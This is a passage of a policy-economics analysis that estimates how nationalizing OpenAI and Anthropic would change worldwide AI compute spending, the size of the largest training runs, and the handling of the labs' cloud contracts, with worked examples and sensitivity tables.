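| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71 percent | Ownership, end of 2025 |
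| Google alone | about 25 percent | Ownership, end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 15 to 20 percent | Use, end of 2025 |
| Five best-equipped labs | probably under half | Use, end of 2025 |

The country shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records. The American lead seems to be growing. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the US share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, though the article wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington. By number of chips, China has about 18 percent of the world total, but many of its chips are slow.

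China could not easily make up the difference at home. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Smuggled chips may have provided about a third of China's compute through 2025. A billion dollars invested in a Beijing lab would therefore add less computing power than the same amount invested in Texas.

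Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies like Google, so a government that took over the two labs would acquire many contracts but relatively few chips. If it failed to pay the rent, the cloud companies would still have the chips and could rent them to someone else.

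By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, though not all of them had been installed. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the total would pass 50 million by the end of 2026. A takeover would leave the existing chips in place, so "shrinking" here almost always means growing more slowly.

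### The cost of a gigawatt

Hardware accounts for most of the roughly $40 billion that a one-gigawatt data center costs. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the largest AI system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had $7 billion of hardware and drew 300 megawatts. That comes to about $23 billion per gigawatt, excluding buildings and power equipment.

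Since labs mostly rent, the yearly price matters more to them, and the published contracts imply very different prices. Anthropic agreed to spend $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). That averages $2 billion per gigawatt per year. Its agreement with Google, reportedly $200 billion over five years for another 5 gigawatts, averages $8 billion (The Decoder gives the capacity and cites The Information for the deal). Both averages understate the price of a working gigawatt, because the capacity arrives gradually and the lab pays little for it before it arrives.

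OpenAI's past spending is a better guide. Its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, and it reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. If its capacity grew evenly, it paid about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. At that price, a lab that raised $1 billion and spent 70 percent of it on computing could rent about 54 megawatts for a year.

### How much less the world would spend

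The change in spending on compute after a takeover depends on how much the government spends, how much investors redirect, and how much the labs would have raised without the takeover:

change in compute spending = S·c_s + R·Σ(d_j·c_j) − F·c_0

F is the outside money the labs would have raised. S is the state money that replaces it, and R is the money the labs' investors can put elsewhere. Each d_j is a diversion ratio, the share of R that goes to alternative j. Each c is the share of its money that a recipient spends on compute, with c_0 for the private labs, c_s for the state lab and c_j for alternative j. Σ means multiplying d_j by c_j for each alternative and adding the results.

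All the amounts in this example are assumptions. The labs would have raised 100 without nationalization. The government spends 50, and investors have only 80 because some of them lost money in the takeover. They put 20 percent of that 80 into foreign labs, 10 percent into open-weight developers and 30 percent into application companies, and take the other 40 percent out of AI.

| Recipient | Money | Share spent on compute | Compute spending |
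|---|---|---|---|
| Private labs, without a takeover | 100 | 0.7 | 70 |
| State lab | 50 | 0.7 | 35 |
| Foreign labs | 16 | 0.7 | 11.2 |
| Open-weight developers | 8 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| Application companies | 24 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Outside AI | 32 | 0 | 0 |

Compute spending falls from 70 to 55.8, or by about 20 percent. Of the 55.8, the state lab spends 35 and everybody else spends 20.8. To prevent any fall, the government would have to spend about 70 in total. Of that, 70 percent, or 49, would go to compute, which together with the other 20.8 roughly equals the original compute spending. The government would not need to match the 100 that investors would have provided, because some of their money is still spent on compute elsewhere.

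Not all of the 20.8 outside the state project would go abroad. Application companies would probably run much of their software in American data centers, and some open-weight developers are American. If only the foreign labs' computing moved abroad, it would account for a fifth of the new total, and if the open-weight developers' computing moved too, the share abroad would be 29 percent. Even a fifth might overstate how much computing would be abroad, because foreign labs can also rent machines in Virginia, although Washington still would not own that compute.

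Two of the example's assumptions are close to figures from 2026. The example gives foreign developers 16 percent of what the labs would have raised, and they might be able to use about 15 percent of the possible total in the first year ($46 billion of $300 billion). It also assumes that 40 percent leaves AI, and public buyers, who could easily sell, contributed 41 percent of the money in the year's largest share sales. That is weak support, because some public buyers would surely stay and some strategic investors might not.

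### Changing the assumptions

If F is $300 billion, compute spending in the example would fall by about $43 billion a year. That amount would rent a little over 3 gigawatts at OpenAI's 2025 price. Some forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined 10 to 12 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Congress would have to provide about $211 billion a year to prevent the fall, roughly what the federal government spends on all research and development.

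The table varies one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Compute spending without and with the takeover | Difference | State money that prevents a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 and 55.8 | −20 percent | 70 |
| Labs spend 58 percent on compute | 58 and 47.9 | −17 percent | 67 |
| Gulf projects cannot get chips | 70 and 50.9 | −27 percent | 77 |
| Owners receive full compensation over ten years | 70 and 72.2 | +3 percent | 47 |

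The 58 percent comes from Anthropic's accounts. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, about 58 percent of its revenue. If the private, state and foreign labs all spend this share, the result hardly changes, because the lower share applies to both sides of the comparison. The uncertainty about c therefore matters little unless a state lab spends its money very differently from a private one.

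The Gulf case assumes that export controls keep chips from the region and that the money meant for Gulf developers goes unused instead of moving to Paris or Tokyo. Those developers account for $20 billion of the $46 billion that foreign developers might use, so without them foreign labs' compute spending falls from 11.2 to 6.3.

Full compensation has the largest effect in the table. In the earlier example of a lab worth $1.5 trillion, owners kept $1.4 trillion after repaying loans, almost twelve times the $120 billion that investors had set aside for its next stock sale. Spread over ten years, the payment more than doubles what they can invest each year. The calculation limits foreign labs to the 16 they received before, because they would have no more power or staff, but compute spending still ends slightly higher than it started. This may be too optimistic, because it assumes that application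 companies and open-weight developers can use more than twice as much money.

The amount of state money matters more than any of these changes, and investors' choices could not make up for the loss if Congress stopped funding the labs. Compute spending would fall by 70 percent if the government bought the labs and then spent nothing on them, and would rise by 30 percent if it spent 100.

The formula leaves out the labs' customers, who already pay for a large part of the computing. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion more than covered its compute bill. If a state lab stopped selling to the public, it would lose the revenue that pays for about $39 billion of computing a year, almost as much as the $43 billion fall in the example. The net loss would be smaller, because some customers would switch to Google or the hosts of open-weight models, which would need more chips to serve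 them.

F may also be too high for any single year, because labs raise money well before they spend it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Adding Anthropic's $39 billion brings the total to $89 billion, far less than the $210 billion implied by spending 70 percent of $300 billion. Much of the money raised in 2026 will pay for compute in 2027 and later, and a takeover would reduce spending over those years.

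Lower prices would partly offset the fall in how much computing is bought. If prices dropped by 10 percent, 55.8 would buy what 62 had bought before, and the loss would be 11 percent instead of 20. Even the 20 percent loss would put a buyer only about three months behind when new capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year.

The $43 billion is a yearly rent, and the 3.3 gigawatts it pays for would cost about $130 billion to build. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, puts worldwide spending on data centers in 2026 at almost $1 trillion, of which the largest American technology companies account for about $670 billion. If developers cancelled $130 billion of construction, they would cut a year's worldwide spending by about 13 percent.

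### Total compute and the largest training run

The world could keep the same amount of frontier compute and still lose its largest training runs. Suppose two American labs each spend 35 units of money on compute. After a takeover, the state lab spends 14 and eight other labs spend 7 each. Total spending is still 70, but the largest lab's budget has fallen from 35 to 14. If every lab uses the same fraction of its compute for its biggest model, the largest training run shrinks by 60 percent.

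That matters because training with more computing power generally produces a more capable model, so eight small runs would not be expected to match one large run. The eight labs might find better methods, since each would try something different, and they could serve more customers between them, but they would also repeat a lot of each other's work.

Training at this scale is easiest in one place, where chips can exchange data quickly. The computing power of the largest data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Pilz and colleagues project that if earlier trends continued, the leading system would need $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power by 2030. Foreign developers' $46 billion would pay for a little over one gigawatt in total, spread over many sites.

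The original example has the opposite result. Total spending falls by a fifth, but the largest project is as well funded as before, because the state lab spends 35, as much as each of the two private labs did. If private labs had been training two similar models, the state could train one and put the rest of its computing into experiments.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this pooling effect for a project that combines all Western development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work). The research organization expects pooled compute to speed up the project but lists several things that could cancel the gain. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer teams might produce fewer new ideas. Forethought calls its analysis a rough note and doesn't estimate the net effect.

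Pooling the computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic would bring a fairly small gain. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic had at least 1 million. Together they had about 60 percent more than OpenAI alone. OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing power each year, and at that rate it would have reached the combined amount by itself in about four months. Bureaucracy could slow the state down every year and so offset this one-time gain.

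The government would also struggle to use all the chips for one model. Anthropic's chips come from several makers, OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia, and software written for one kind of chip often runs badly on another. The chips are also spread across different states. Pilz and colleagues expect developers to spread more of their training over several locations as they run short of power, which would help, but the government would still find it easier to run the two companies' chips separately at first.

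Public AI supercomputers have grown more slowly than private ones. Between 2019 and 2025, the performance of the leading company-owned systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, and that of the leading public systems by 1.9. If a state lab started level with its private rivals and both continued at these rates, the state lab would have about a third of its rivals' computing power after three years. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because a nationalized lab would begin with far more money and experience than a university, but its budget would depend on Congress every year.

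If the law left Google alone, the largest training run might take place there. Google's AI lab, DeepMind, probably used a little under half of Google's installed chips at the end of 2025, which would give it about as much computing power as OpenAI. Google could move some of the rest from its cloud business to DeepMind when contracts with outside customers ended. In that case, the takeover of OpenAI and Anthropic would have little effect on the frontier, at least for a while.

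Forethought also warns that China might respond to a single Western project by pooling its own labs. That could make China's largest training run bigger without adding any chips to the world total. But China has few sites to work with. Huawei's large data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

A more dangerous response would be to try to slow the Americans down. Forethought gives the example of a blockade of Taiwan. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, so a blockade could cut the world's supply far more than any withdrawal by investors. It would also hurt China. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to a disruption in chip supplies.

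### Who would honor the labs' contracts

The largest sums at stake are those the labs have already promised to pay. Anthropic's obligations, mostly for computing, reached $900.9 billion in a November filing, up from an October estimate of about $800 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

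If the government bought Anthropic's shares, the company would still exist and still owe the money. Many large contracts allow renegotiation when a customer changes owners, so a cloud company might have that right, but it would have little reason to drive away a customer backed by the Treasury.

The cloud companies would be worse off if the government took only the weights and the staff. Anthropic would then have enormous bills and no business, and its creditors would compete for its cash and whatever compensation it received. They might have no direct claim against the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's entire output for a year, which made a customer's contract worthless. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the customer nothing, because it had taken the steel and only prevented the contract from being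 carried out.

Anthropic's agreements would leave a new owner little room to cut spending on compute. Sean lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google by 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by 2033. Together they average about $34 billion a year. If Anthropic uses less than it promised, it has to pay Google and Amazon the difference. A state lab that honored these contracts would gain nothing by leaving the machines idle, so it would probably use them or let someone else do so.

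The Microsoft agreement is more flexible. Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity Microsoft has not delivered, and Microsoft said in October that some of the chips it rents from others were running late. Officials who wanted to cut costs would probably start with this agreement. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's October filing, so the company is relying heavily on capacity it does not yet use.

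The interest rate on new Broadcom notes covering Anthropic's chip rent rises from 9 to 13 percent during what the agreement calls a breach period, Rijo reports. Each $10 billion of notes issued in such a period would cost about $400 million more a year. A government that could borrow at a much lower rate would save money by repaying the notes, if the agreement allowed it.

Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promises. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that these customers can leave at any time. The compute payments due in the first year roughly equal the company's annualized third-quarter revenue, so if customers left or the government turned them away, taxpayers would have to cover almost all of those payments.

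Congress might be able to nationalize Anthropic without voting any money for computing for a year or two, because the government would also get the company's cash of close to $250 billion. Even with no revenue, that cash could cover the existing compute commitments until about spring 2029, if payments after the first year were spread evenly and the cash paid for nothing else. Computing capacity would fall short later, because nobody would have ordered the new data centers.

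In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of the $2 trillion in future business that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had under contract, according to The Decoder. If the government refused to honor the labs' contracts, the lenders that finance data centers would doubt that the remaining contracts would be honored, and developers would cancel sites long before a shortage of new investors forced them to. If the government paid the labs' bills as they came due, the cloud companies could keep building for several years, even if every former shareholder had left AI.
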